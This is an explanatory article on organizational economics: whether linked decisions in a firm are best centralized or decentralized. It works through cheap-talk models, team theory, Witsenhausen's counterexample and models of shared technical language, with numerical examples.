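# Centralized or decentralized decisions when several informed agents must coordinate

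## What is being decided when linked decisions are centralized or decentralized?

Any organization with several parts has to settle who makes the decisions that affect more than one part. Economists treat this as a choice between centralization and decentralization. A common example is a multinational company that sells the same kind of product in the United States and Japan. Each regional manager knows what local customers want, and a design made only for them would sell best there. But two designs cost more to develop and build than one. Making the designs more alike saves more money but suits each market less well. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) used a version of this example to introduce the model that is now standard.

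A decision right is the authority to choose a particular action, and this company has two, one for each design. Under centralization, a headquarters manager who cares about the whole company's profit hears reports from both regions and chooses both designs. Under decentralization, each regional manager chooses one design, usually after the two have exchanged messages. A region's local conditions are the facts that only its manager can observe, here the tastes of local buyers. A design that misses local tastes causes an adaptation loss, and a difference between the two designs causes a coordination loss.

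*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) discussed this choice for whole economies, rather than firms, long before anyone modeled it. Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics sent to a central board leave most of this out because they lump together things that differ in location and quality, so the "man on the spot" must make the decisions. But this person also needs enough information from elsewhere to fit those decisions to everyone else's. In a market, prices provide that information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without ever learning why. Two managers designing a product have no such price to guide them, so they have to talk to each other.

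The business historian Alfred Chandler instead emphasized coordination. In a 1977 passage quoted by Alonso and colleagues, he described a company with many units and no managerial hierarchy as little more than "a federation of autonomous offices". Such a federation might save a little on information and transactions, but it could not provide the administrative coordination that Chandler considered the central function of modern business. Alfred Sloan, the long-time head of General Motors, thought that committees of largely independent managers could do much of that work. Together, Hayek's and Chandler's views suggest a simple rule of decentralizing when local fit matters most and centralizing when coordination does.

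### Two divisions, two decisions

To see whether the rule holds, write d1 and d2 for the two designs, treated as points on a line, and θ1 and θ2 for the designs that would suit American and Japanese buyers best. Alonso and colleagues give the two divisions these profits:

profit 1 = −(d1 − θ1)² − δ(d1 − d2)²

profit 2 = −(d2 − θ2)² − δ(d1 − d2)²

The highest profit either division could earn is set at zero, so each division's profit shows how far it falls short of that maximum. The first term is the adaptation loss and the second is the coordination loss. Both are squared, so a miss twice as large costs four times as much. The need for coordination, δ, is zero or greater. At δ = 0, neither division's profit depends on the other's design. At δ = 1, a gap between the two designs costs each division as much as an equally large gap between its design and its customers' tastes. Both divisions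 bear the coordination loss, so it counts twice in the company's total.

Suppose δ = 1 and tastes lie on opposite sides of the average, with θ1 = 1 and θ2 = −1. The formulas then give these losses for the company as a whole:

| How the designs come out | d1 | d2 | Adaptation loss | Coordination loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fits its own market exactly | 1 | −1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
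| One common design | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| First best | 0.20 | −0.20 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 |
| Each manager knows both tastes but cares only about one division | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 |

The first best is what a decision maker who cared about total profit would choose if they knew everything. It is a compromise in which the two designs are close but not identical. As δ grows, the two designs move towards a single design halfway between the two tastes.

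The last row of the table shows the effect of own-division bias, written λ. Manager 1 maximizes λ times profit 1 plus (1 − λ) times profit 2, and manager 2 does the reverse. At λ = 1/2, a manager weighs both divisions equally and wants what headquarters wants. At λ = 1, a manager cares only about the home division. In the example, managers with λ = 1 leave the designs too far apart even with full information, because each ignores the coordination loss the other division bears. Alonso and colleagues take λ as given. They expect bias because a manager's pay, career and appraisals tend to follow the results of the manager's own division, where skill and effort show up most clearly. If a company could simply set λ to 1/2, it would do so, and it would no longer matter who made the decisions.

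Each θ is equally likely to take any value in a range centred on zero, and the two are independent, so knowing American tastes does not help predict Japanese ones. Manager 1 sees only θ1, manager 2 sees only θ2, and the headquarters manager sees neither. Because the two managers report on independent facts, nobody can check one report against the other. When two advisers have observed the same fact, a listener can compare their reports and respond to any disagreement with an action that both of them dislike, which can be enough to keep both honest.

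The company first assigns the decision rights to maximize expected total profit. The managers then learn their local conditions and simultaneously send one round of messages, to headquarters under centralization (vertical communication) or to each other under decentralization (horizontal communication). Finally, whoever holds the decision rights chooses d1 and d2. Under decentralization, the two managers make these choices simultaneously.

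The company can commit only to the first of these steps. It can't promise to use reports in a particular way, pay managers according to what they report, or reclaim authority over a decision before it is due. This is a strong assumption, since an organization that could commit to more could always do at least as well by centralizing. But it fits a familiar situation, in which a boss who has heard a report does whatever then looks best, and everyone who reports to that boss knows it.

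### When talk is cheap

Without such promises, the managers' messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, nobody can verify them and they bind no one. The listener forms a belief and acts on it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that every such situation has at least one "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages convey no information. If the listener ignores all messages, the speaker has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, the listener is right to ignore them. Whether a more informative equilibrium exists depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree.

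This reason for knowledge to stay local differs from Hayek's. He had in mind knowledge that is hard to put into a form that can be passed on, whereas a regional manager in the model could describe local tastes in a sentence but has a motive not to. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), a plain-language account of the research, makes the practical point that cheap communications technology does not remove the case for leaving decisions with the people who have the knowledge, because technical limits are not the only obstacle to sharing it.

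The basic result predates the two-division model and concerns one speaker and one listener. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the better-informed speaker never reveals the exact fact in equilibrium, only a range in which it lies. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more the listener gains from the conversation.

### One informed manager: advice or delegation

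In a simpler case, headquarters has to choose a design for the American market alone. The best design for the company, x, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the American manager knows it. The manager would like a design slightly higher than x, by a fixed amount b, perhaps because a more elaborate product brings more prestige. (Here b is a distance between designs, whereas λ is a weight on profits.) Headquarters' loss is the square of the distance between the chosen design and x. It can ask the manager for advice and then choose, or it can let the manager decide.

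When b = 0.1, a manager whose reports were always believed would add 0.1 to the truth. Headquarters would soon learn to subtract it, so exact reports cannot last. Coarse reports can last, for example if the manager says only "low" for values below 0.3 and "high" for values above it. Headquarters then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A manager who sees exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so is indifferent between the messages. Anyone who sees a lower value prefers to say "low" and anyone who sees a higher one prefers "high", so the reports are truthful but vague. With a bias of this size, no equilibrium has more than two ranges.

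Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works out the comparison with delegation for this case. If the manager decides, the design is always b too high and headquarters loses b². If the manager advises and the reports divide the possibilities into n ranges, headquarters loses 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3 on average. For several sizes of bias, and the most informative reports possible at each, the losses are:

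| Bias b | Ranges the manager can credibly report | Loss with advice | Loss with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Delegation is better for headquarters whenever the manager's advice would carry any information. It is still better when advice would carry none, as long as the manager's bias is below about 0.289, because a manager who errs somewhat in a known direction decides better than headquarters would by guessing. Above that bias, headquarters should keep the decision, and asking for advice would not help.

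The loss from advice exceeds the loss from delegation by the largest proportion when the manager is nearly unbiased. As the bias b gets smaller, the loss from delegation shrinks with b², while the loss from advice shrinks only in proportion to b, at roughly b/3. A small bias barely distorts the decision if the manager makes it, but it still limits the manager's reports to coarse ranges.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows more generally that a principal does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, describe the choice as a trade-off between losing control by delegating and losing information by asking for advice. They list conditions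 that can make advice the better option, including that the principal doesn't know the direction or strength of the agent's bias, that the agent knows only part of what matters, or that the principal has private information too. They also point out that real organizations centralize often enough to suggest that the case for delegation is not decisive.

### What a second informed manager adds

In the one-manager case, delegation ends the conversation. The person who decides already knows everything relevant, so the company pays for the manager's bias and for nothing else. Bring Japan back and this is no longer true. The American manager knows American tastes, but the best American design also depends on the Japanese design, which depends on tastes that only the Japanese manager has seen. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, manager 1's best choice is a weighted average:

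d1 = [λ/(λ + δ)] × θ1 + [δ/(λ + δ)] × (the d2 that manager 1 expects)

With λ = 1 and δ = 1, the manager gives equal weight to what they know and to a guess about a colleague. Raising δ to 9 increases the weight on the guess to nine-tenths.

If the two self-interested managers in the earlier case (θ1 = 1, θ2 = −1 and δ = 1) cannot talk, each expects the other to choose the average, zero, so they choose 0.5 and −0.5. The company loses 2.5, compared with 1.78 when the managers know each other's tastes and 2 when a headquarters that knows neither taste orders one common design. Opposite tastes are the hard case for managers who cannot talk. If both regions had wanted 1, the managers would have chosen 0.5 each and the company would have lost 0.5 in total, compared with 2 under the uninformed headquarters.

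Delegating the decisions therefore moves the communication problem without removing it. Under centralization, two managers with reasons to shade the truth report to someone who has seen nothing first-hand. Under decentralization, each manager decides with half the facts and relies for the rest on a colleague who also has reasons to shade the truth. Even a very large δ need not favour centralization. It makes managers depend heavily on facts they cannot see, which would favour the centre if the quality of the messages stayed the same. But δ also changes what each manager gains by exaggerating, and so the quality of the messages.

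## Who should decide if everyone wants the same thing?

Suppose that own-division bias disappears from the two-division company, so that λ is 1/2 and everyone wants the highest total profit. Nobody then has a reason to shade a report, but the American and Japanese managers still know different things and may not manage to tell each other everything. Economists call a group whose members have different information but the same objective a team. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) began the theory of how teams should act.

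Arrow (1982) states the team decision problem compactly in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*. At the start nobody knows certain facts, though everyone knows how likely each possibility is. Each agent then learns some of the facts and makes a decision. The problem is to choose in advance a rule for each agent, linking what they learn to what they do, so that the team's expected result is as good as possible. The rules must meet a condition Arrow calls informational feasibility: no decision can depend on something its maker does not know.

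In Arrow's example, each manager controls the supply of one resource, and a joint product needs equal amounts of all of them. Whatever a manager keeps has a less valuable use at home. Managers know only their own supplies, so they risk sending material that the others cannot match. Arrow proves that the best rule is for every manager to send everything up to the same fixed limit and keep the rest. With two resources, supplies equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a joint product worth 1 per unit and a home use worth 0.25 per unit, the best limit is 0.5. The team then earns 0.354 on average, compared with 0.25 if the managers never cooperate, 0.333 if they always send everything and 0.417 if both know both supplies.

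A central planner could calculate the ceiling beforehand, and the managers would need no orders or messages on the day. If they can send the planner rough signals about their supplies, the planner can also update the ceiling. A planner can therefore design the rules while the managers make the decisions, a combination that is easy to miss when simply contrasting centralized and decentralized structures.

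### Checking one rule at a time

Finding the best set of rules is hard because each agent's best rule depends on everyone else's. Arrow's derivation uses a simpler test of whether any one agent could do better by changing its rule while the others keep theirs. If none could, the rules are person-by-person optimal, which Basar notes is the same as a Nash equilibrium when the agents are a team.

The best joint rules always pass the test that no agent can improve the result by changing its own rule alone, but bad ones can pass it too. Suppose two offices must each choose software A or B. The company earns 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. When both use B, neither office can raise earnings by switching alone, but the company would earn more if both switched to A.

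Quadratic losses rule out this kind of trap. If the team's loss is smooth and strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, in the agents' decisions, and no agent can reduce it alone, then the agents cannot reduce it together. The result goes back to Radner and Marschak (1955), in *Team Decision Problems*, which appeared in a journal in 1962. Someone on the side of a smooth bowl can always get lower by moving either north–south or east–west, and only at the bottom does neither direction help. The result does not apply to the software example, which has two separate low points with higher ground between them.

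The theorem also requires that no agent's decision change what another agent observes. If the random facts also follow normal distributions, the best rules are linear, meaning each decision is a constant multiple of what the agent observes, plus perhaps another constant. Outside such special cases, the problem can be very difficult. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general version is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

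### The two divisions without bias

The two-division company's loss is a sum of squares of the kind the theorem covers. Let δ = 1 and let the total variance of local tastes be 1, meaning that θ1² + θ2² averages 1. A headquarters that knows neither θ1 nor θ2 does best by choosing the average design, zero, for both markets. The designs then match perfectly, and the adaptation loss averages 1.

If the two managers make the decisions but cannot talk, each expects the other to choose zero. At λ = 1/2, manager 1's best choice then simplifies to d1 = θ1/(1 + 2δ), and manager 2 follows the same rule with θ2. Because each rule is the best reply to the other and the loss is quadratic, no other pair of rules gives a lower loss. At δ = 1, each manager moves a third of the way from the average design to the local ideal. The adaptation loss is 4/9 and the coordination loss, counted for both divisions,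 is 2/9, for a total of 2/3. If the managers had λ = 1, they would move halfway and the total loss would be 3/4.

With full information, the best designs differ by a fifth as much as tastes do, and the loss is 2/5. Unbiased divisions that don't communicate therefore achieve five-ninths of the reduction in loss from 1 to 2/5.

How good must reports to headquarters be to beat that? Let S be the communication loss, the share of the variance in tastes that the listener still does not know after hearing the messages. On the share it learns, 1 − S, headquarters reaches the first best and loses 2/5 per unit of variance. On the share it does not learn, it can only choose the average, and loses 1 per unit. Its total loss is

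2/5 × (1 − S) + S = 2/5 + 3/5 × S

This is below 2/3 only if S is below 4/9. For any δ, the threshold is (2δ/(1 + 2δ))², which is about 0.03 when δ is 0.1 and about 0.91 when δ is 10. So when coordination matters a great deal, a headquarters that has learned only a tenth of the relevant information does better than two managers who cannot talk to each other. This gives only limited support to Chandler's view, because the comparison favors headquarters, which receives reports while the managers receive nothing.

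### Why a centre cannot win on equal terms

If both managers receive the messages that headquarters would have received, each can work out what headquarters would have ordered and do it, which gives the same result as centralization. Each manager can also use information about their own market that the messages left out. The best decentralized rules are therefore never worse than the best centralized ones. This argument does not depend on quadratic losses, the number of divisions or how vague the messages are.

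In the two-division case, the managers act as headquarters would on the information their messages convey. On the information the messages leave out, they act like divisions that don't communicate, and lose 2/3 per unit of variance, while headquarters would lose 1. Their total loss is 2/5 + 4/15 × S.

| Communication loss S | Loss if headquarters decides | Loss if the divisions hear the same messages and decide |
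|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1/4 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 4/9 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 1 (no information) | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The two structures tie in the first row, as they do in the model of Alonso and colleagues when bias is zero. Managers in that model face no technical limit on what they can communicate, so without bias they share all their information. Arrow similarly observes that in older theories of planning, all the relevant information eventually reaches everyone, so it hardly matters who decides.

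Any advantage of letting headquarters decide must therefore come from something the copying argument leaves out. Managers who care more about their own divisions would not want to copy headquarters' orders, and they would not send each other the same messages they send to headquarters. Copying also requires every division to receive every message and repeat headquarters' calculations, which may take too much time or attention in a large organization. Finally, headquarters may get better messages because divisions understand it more easily than they understand one another.

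A team may also need someone to choose among several workable sets of rules, as in the software example, but that person only has to announce "use A" once.

### When one agent's action is another's evidence

In the two-division model, the managers decide at the same time, so neither can learn from the other's design. If the American design instead goes on sale first and the Japanese manager can study it, the American manager's choice affects both American sales and what the Japanese manager learns. This sort of complication can cause difficulty even in problems with quadratic losses, normal distributions and linear equations, contrary to what many control engineers once expected. Witsenhausen (1968) showed this in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* with a problem that has only two decisions.

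A number x is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The first agent sees x exactly and can shift it. The second agent sees the shifted number with random noise of variance 1 added, then guesses the shifted number. The team's penalty is k² times the square of the shift, plus the square of the error in the guess. The first agent has the better information, but only its action is penalised directly.

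Suppose x has a standard deviation of 10 and k² is 0.01. If the first agent does nothing, the second agent can guess a value close to the blurred reading, and the average loss is about 1. If the first agent shifts x all the way to zero, the second agent knows the value exactly, but the shift gives an average loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1. The best pair of linear rules has an average loss of 0.99, which is hardly any better.

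In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first agent moves x to 10 if it is positive and to −10 if it is negative. The second agent then sees a reading close to 10 or −10, can almost always tell which value x has, and makes practically no error. The total cost averages about 0.40, nearly all of it from the first agent's shifts, which is less than half the cost of the best linear rules. Using more than two target values reduces the cost further.

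The person-by-person test fails here because neither agent, acting alone, can improve on the best linear pair of rules. If either agent uses its rule from that pair, the other can do no better than a linear rule. Rounding x to 10 or −10 helps only if the second agent expects it, and expecting it helps only if the first agent does it. The team is in the same position as the two offices that both use software B, although this is hard to see from the formulas. Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists but could not find it.

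In *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, Bansal and Basar studied a family of two-stage problems that includes this one and found that linear rules remain best whenever the loss has no term that multiplies one decision by the other. Witsenhausen's loss has such a term, because the guess has to match a number that the first agent has altered. The coordination loss has one too, because expanding (d1 − d2)² gives −2 × d1 × d2. Companies where one division infers another's local conditions from its decisions could therefore face the same difficulty.

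Standard theory had established that linear rules are best only where a single controller with perfect memory makes all the decisions. Witsenhausen expected the difference to matter in practice for systems with widely separated or moving control stations, such as air traffic and space missions, where messages are delayed, noisy and costly. He argued that designing such a system should include designing its communication. Centralizing information makes good rules much easier to find. The copying argument still holds, because agents who all had the centre's information could do what the centre would do.

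### When messages get lost

A firm that cannot make its messages reliable can change its jobs instead. In *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos 2006), a firm has n tasks, and each has a main action that should fit facts only the worker in charge can see. Other tasks contain supporting actions that should match that main action. Workers tell each other about their local facts, but each message gets through only with probability p, and the sender never learns whether it did. The firm can reduce the problem by giving each worker several tasks (t), since a worker needs no messages to coordinate their own tasks, but less specialized workers are less productive.

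Dessein and Santos show how far a worker should depart from the agreed plan to suit local facts. The best departure is this fraction of a full adjustment:

φ / [φ + β(n − t)(1 − p)]

Here φ is the importance of adaptation and β is the importance of coordination. With 12 tasks, φ = 3 and β = 1, a worker with a single task should adjust by only 21 per cent when no messages get through. If half of them get through, the worker should adjust by 35 per cent.

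Better communication can make jobs narrower or broader. It makes specialists easier to coordinate, which favors narrower jobs, but it also makes it worthwhile to let workers adapt more, which increases the need for coordination and favors broader jobs. In a numerical example with the same values, each worker should have one task if no messages get through, four if half do, and one again if all do.

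If local adaptation is not very valuable, a firm with highly interdependent tasks should stop adapting altogether. Its workers specialize completely and follow a fixed plan, as on an assembly line, and nobody has to report anything. Similarly, the designs of silent divisions in the two-division model converge on the average as δ grows. Here, coordination comes from a plan drawn up in advance, not from a headquarters that gathers reports and issues orders. Dessein and Santos point to a 1986 comparison of Japanese and American firms in which more interdependent tasks were associated with more specialized workers, though the relationship was only weakly significant.

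Problems arise when workers adapt without a reliable way to tell each other. Dessein and Santos borrow an example from a management book about camera design at Kodak. Groups designed the parts at the same time, from the same basic plan, but did not report the improvements they made along the way. The finished parts usually did not fit together.

*Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) adds that when attention is scarce, a firm should use communication to coordinate only a few tasks and carry out the rest as planned. *Specialists and Generalists in Adaptive Organizations* (Takahashi, 2025) drops the assumption that everyone's job is equally broad and looks for the best mix of specialists, who adapt well, and generalists, who coordinate well.

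### Shared words and translators

Even when a message arrives, the receiver may understand it differently from the sender. In 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing everyone on board. One cause was that the Air Force used the word "aircraft" to include helicopters, while the Army pilots did not. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2006) uses the case to introduce a team model in which people can learn only a limited number of technical words.

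In the model, a salesman meets clients and describes their problems to an engineer. Each word covers a set of problems, and the engineer has to search through the whole set, which takes longer when the word is vague. The best code has precise words for common problems and vague ones for rare problems. Suppose there are three problems, which occur 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the time, and the two people can learn only two words. They should give the most common problem its own word and use the other word for the remaining two. The engineer then considers 1.4 possibilities per client on average.

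A second service has its own salesman and engineer, and there the third problem is the common one. The services could help each other when one is overloaded and the other idle, but only if they share a code. A shared code suits each service less well than its own code, and it raises the average search to 1.6 possibilities.

Two services should share a code only if vague words don't cost too much. Suppose each salesman has no client 40 per cent of the time, one client 20 per cent of the time and two clients 40 per cent of the time, and each engineer can serve only one client per period. The services handle 1.2 clients per period on average if they work separately and 1.52 if they work together. If each possibility the engineer considers costs 35 per cent of a client's value, a common code earns 0.67 of a client's value per period and separate codes earn 0.61. If each possibility costs 50 per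 cent, the common code earns 0.30 and separate codes earn 0.36.

A mixture of shared and private words is never the best choice in the basic model. An engineer who listens to two salesmen with partly different vocabularies has to learn both, which uses up capacity that could have made a single vocabulary more precise. Crémer and his co-authors concede that this result is too strong, since real supervisors can often learn more words than their subordinates. But it helps explain why companies tend either to standardize their terms or to let departments keep their own jargon.

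The company can also hire a manager who knows both codes and translates whenever a client moves from one service to the other. Crémer and colleagues show that a common code is best when vague words cost the company little, a translator when they cost a moderate amount, and complete separation when they cost a lot. So a hierarchy can be worth paying for even in a team with no conflict of interest. The manager improves messages, while the engineers still solve the clients' problems themselves.

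Information technology makes searching easier, so vague words become less of a problem. Crémer and colleagues therefore expect it to lead to more common codes, more direct contact between units and fewer layers of management. They describe a change of this kind in the development of the B-2 bomber, where a common set of categories let teams talk directly instead of through superiors who translated for them.

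## How much will biased managers reveal, and to whom?

Even managers who share one goal can lose messages or misread them. Once own-division bias λ rises above 1/2, the American and Japanese managers also have a reason to mislead. Alonso and colleagues work out how strong that reason is when a manager reports to headquarters and when he reports to the other manager, and the two differ. The numbers below use λ = 0.75, so each manager gives a dollar of his own division's profit three times the weight of a dollar of the other's.

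### Exaggerating to headquarters

Suppose δ = 1 and the American manager sees that American tastes are at θ1 = 1. The manager doesn't know Japanese tastes, so the best guess is the average, zero. If headquarters believes a truthful report and also expects average tastes in Japan, it sets the American design at 0.6 and the Japanese design at 0.4.

The manager accepts that the designs should be close but wants a different compromise than headquarters does. Headquarters counts the coordination loss of both divisions, so it gives a gap between the designs twice the weight of an equal mismatch between the American design and its market. For the manager, the ratio is δ/λ, or about 1.33. The manager also cares less than headquarters about how well the Japanese design suits Japan. If the manager could choose both designs, they would pick 0.79 for the American one and 0.63 for the Japanese one.

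A false report can achieve part of this. If headquarters thought American tastes were at 1.29, it would choose 0.77 and 0.51, and no other belief would suit the manager better. If Japanese tastes are average, the lie cuts the manager's weighted loss from 0.20 to 0.17 and raises the company's loss from 0.40 to 0.45.

The general formula comes from the same steps. Write down the designs that headquarters would choose for any belief about θ1, put them into the manager's weighted loss, and find the belief that makes this loss smallest. The manager wants headquarters to believe θ1 × (1 + bC), where

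bC = (2λ − 1)δ / (λ + δ)

This exaggeration factor is a proportion, unlike the fixed distance b in the single-manager case. The further a manager's market is from average, the more the manager wants to exaggerate that difference, and a manager whose market is exactly average has no wish to mislead.

The factor is zero for an unbiased manager (λ = 1/2). It is also zero when δ = 0, because headquarters then fits each design to its own market. It rises with δ because headquarters gives less weight to American tastes when it chooses the American design. That weight is (1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ), which falls from 1 towards 1/2 as δ grows. The manager expects headquarters to respond only partly to the report, and so wants to exaggerate.

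### Exaggerating to the other manager

Under decentralization the American manager already controls the American design, so the purpose of a false report is to move the Japanese one. With the same numbers, a Japanese manager with average tastes chooses 0.36 after a truthful message, and the American manager chooses 0.64. The American manager would still like an American design of 0.79 and a Japanese design of 0.63. To raise the Japanese design that far, the American manager must convince the Japanese manager that American tastes are at 1.74, so that the Japanese manager expects a much more extreme American design.

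The larger lie also pays better. Headquarters controls both designs and keeps them in fixed proportion to its belief, so no report could give the manager exactly the pair that the manager wants. Here the American manager needs only to push the Japanese design into place and can then choose the American design freely. The exaggeration factor between divisions is

bD = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ) / (λ(1 − λ) + δ)

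The American manager's incentive to exaggerate falls as δ rises, because the Japanese manager then has more reason to follow the American design anyway. At δ = 0.1, a truthful message about θ1 = 1 moves the Japanese design only to 0.11, and the American manager would like 0.26, about two and a half times as far. At δ = 10, the same message moves it to 0.48, and the American manager would like 0.74, about one and a half times as far.

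As δ grows without limit, both factors approach 2λ − 1, which is 0.5 here. By then the company is in effect choosing a single design for both markets. Headquarters would put it halfway between what it believes the two markets' tastes to be, and two managers anxious to match each other would end up in the same place. A manager with λ = 0.75 wants the design three-quarters of the way towards home tastes. To get it there, the manager would need the listener, whether headquarters or a colleague, to believe that home tastes are 1.5 times as extreme as they really are.

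### Honest but vague

These factors measure how strongly a manager is tempted to misreport. As with the single manager, exact reports cannot be sustained in equilibrium, but reports of a range can, provided that a manager whose information falls on the border between two ranges doesn't care which one they report.

Let θ1 be equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. With δ = 1 and the manager reporting to headquarters, the most informative set of ranges has borders at about 0.36, 0.13, 0.05 and so on towards zero, with a mirror image below zero. A manager whose θ1 is 0.36 would like headquarters to believe it is 0.46. The messages for the ranges on either side of 0.36 lead headquarters to believe 0.24 or 0.68, the midpoints of those ranges, which are equally far from 0.46.

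Each range is longer than the one just inside it by 4b times the distance from the average to the border between them, where b is bC or bD depending on who is listening. Messages are therefore precise about markets near the average and coarse about unusual ones. When the other manager is listening, the borders are at about 0.21, 0.04 and 0.01, and a single message covers everything from 0.21 to 1.

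In Crawford and Sobel's standard example with one informed speaker, each range is longer than the last by a fixed amount. With the bias of 0.1 used earlier, that amount was 0.4, so only two ranges fit between 0 and 1. In the two-division model, the extra length shrinks to zero near the average, so any number of ranges can fit. Alonso and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a manager with average local conditions agrees completely with the listener. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker and listener disagree whatever the facts are.

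Managers reveal less than their unlimited vocabulary suggests. In the example, the American manager sends one of the two outermost messages 64 per cent of the time when reporting to headquarters and 79 per cent of the time when reporting to the Japanese manager. Only managers with little out of the ordinary to report can make fine distinctions.

### How much the listener still does not know

Adding up the uncertainty left within all the ranges gives a short formula for the communication loss:

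S = b / (3 + 4b)

With no temptation to exaggerate, S is zero. However strong the temptation becomes, S stays below 1/4, because a manager can always credibly reveal whether local tastes are above or below average, and that alone removes three-quarters of the variance. For λ = 0.75, the formula gives these results:

| Need for coordination δ | Exaggeration factor to headquarters | Exaggeration factor to the other division | S to headquarters | S to the other division |
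|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.48 | 0.018 | 0.166 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.096 | 0.103 |
| Limit as δ grows | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A manager reveals more to headquarters than to the other manager for any λ above 1/2 and any finite δ above zero. Headquarters' interests lie between those of the two divisions, so they are closer to each manager's interests than the other manager's are. The difference is largest when the divisions barely affect each other and shrinks as coordination matters more (higher δ). At δ = 0.1, the other division misses about nine times as much information as headquarters does, but at δ = 10 it misses only 8 per cent more.

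As the links between the divisions' decisions get stronger, managers' reports to headquarters get worse, because the managers foresee a compromise and try to shift it in their favor. Their messages to each other get better, because each has more to lose by ignoring the other. One would expect the opposite if headquarters existed to gather information for closely linked decisions.

Stronger bias makes managers' communication less informative both with headquarters and between divisions, but the effect is larger between divisions. With λ = 1 and δ = 1, S is 0.10 for communication with headquarters and 0.18 for communication with the other division. A higher λ makes the speaker less trustworthy in both cases. Under decentralization, it also makes the listener more selfish, so the speaker has more to gain from misleading them.

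A better-informed headquarters does not necessarily earn more, since the divisional managers always know their own local conditions exactly.

### Would they settle on the most informative language?

All these figures assume that the managers and their listeners use the equilibrium with an unlimited number of ranges. There are many other equilibria, including one in which listeners ignore everything they are told. Alonso and colleagues prove that the unlimited one gives the highest expected total profit, and think it reasonable to expect a company to reach it.

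The number of ranges matters a good deal at first and then hardly at all. For λ = 0.75 and δ = 1, the communication loss is:

| Number of ranges | S to headquarters | S to the other division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| 6 | 0.071 | 0.124 |
| Unlimited | 0.069 | 0.124 |

Six ranges do nearly as well as infinitely many, so the result does not depend on unrealistically detailed messages. But with only two ranges, headquarters has no advantage over a colleague, whatever the values of λ and δ. It would hear less than a colleague if managers told it only "above average" or "below average" while telling each other more. The finding that headquarters hears more therefore depends on managers using about as many ranges with headquarters as with each other.

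The richer equilibria are better for the company, and in the standard one-speaker model there is another reason to expect them. *Selecting Cheap‐Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) proposes a test called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if the speaker whom nobody else would want to imitate does at least as well in it as by being recognized. In the earlier example, where the manager always wants a design 0.1 above the company's ideal, that speaker is the manager who sees x = 0 and would like 0.1. If headquarters ignored all reports, it would choose 0.5. The manager would rather be recognized and get 0, so the uninformative equilibrium fails. With two ranges the manager gets 0.15, which is better than 0, so that equilibrium passes. Under a common technical condition, only the most informative equilibrium passes.

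The test does not carry over easily to two divisions, where the manager nobody would imitate is the one with average tastes. When headquarters ignores all reports, it assumes average tastes, which suits this manager perfectly. So the natural version of the test does not rule out the uninformative equilibrium.

Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, gives a better argument, based on stability. An equilibrium is stable if play that starts slightly away from it returns to it as each side keeps adjusting to what the other did last. The two-division model has what Gordon calls an outward bias, since speakers at both ends want the listener to go further in their direction. He shows that with such a bias, no equilibrium with a finite number of ranges is stable.

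To see why, suppose headquarters ignores all reports, then starts to believe one word at each end of the scale. At first it assumes that only a manager at the very end would use the word. With λ = 0.75 and δ = 1, every manager beyond 0.39 would then want to use it. Once headquarters notices this, it reads the word as 0.69 instead of 1. More managers then start using the word, and the border settles at 0.24, which gives the equilibrium with three ranges. A new, stronger word could upset that equilibrium in the same way, because the most extreme manager always wants to seem more extreme.

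Gordon does not define stability for an equilibrium with an unlimited number of ranges, so his result rules out the other equilibria but does not show that the one Alonso and colleagues use is stable. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach a related conclusion by another route. They assume that speakers who observe higher values send higher messages and that listeners interpret them that way. They then repeatedly delete strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. With an outward bias, the deletions can be made so that every available message stays in use, which eliminates the uninformative outcome. They acknowledge criticisms that the order of deletion can matter and that people do not behave as the method predicts in some well-known games.

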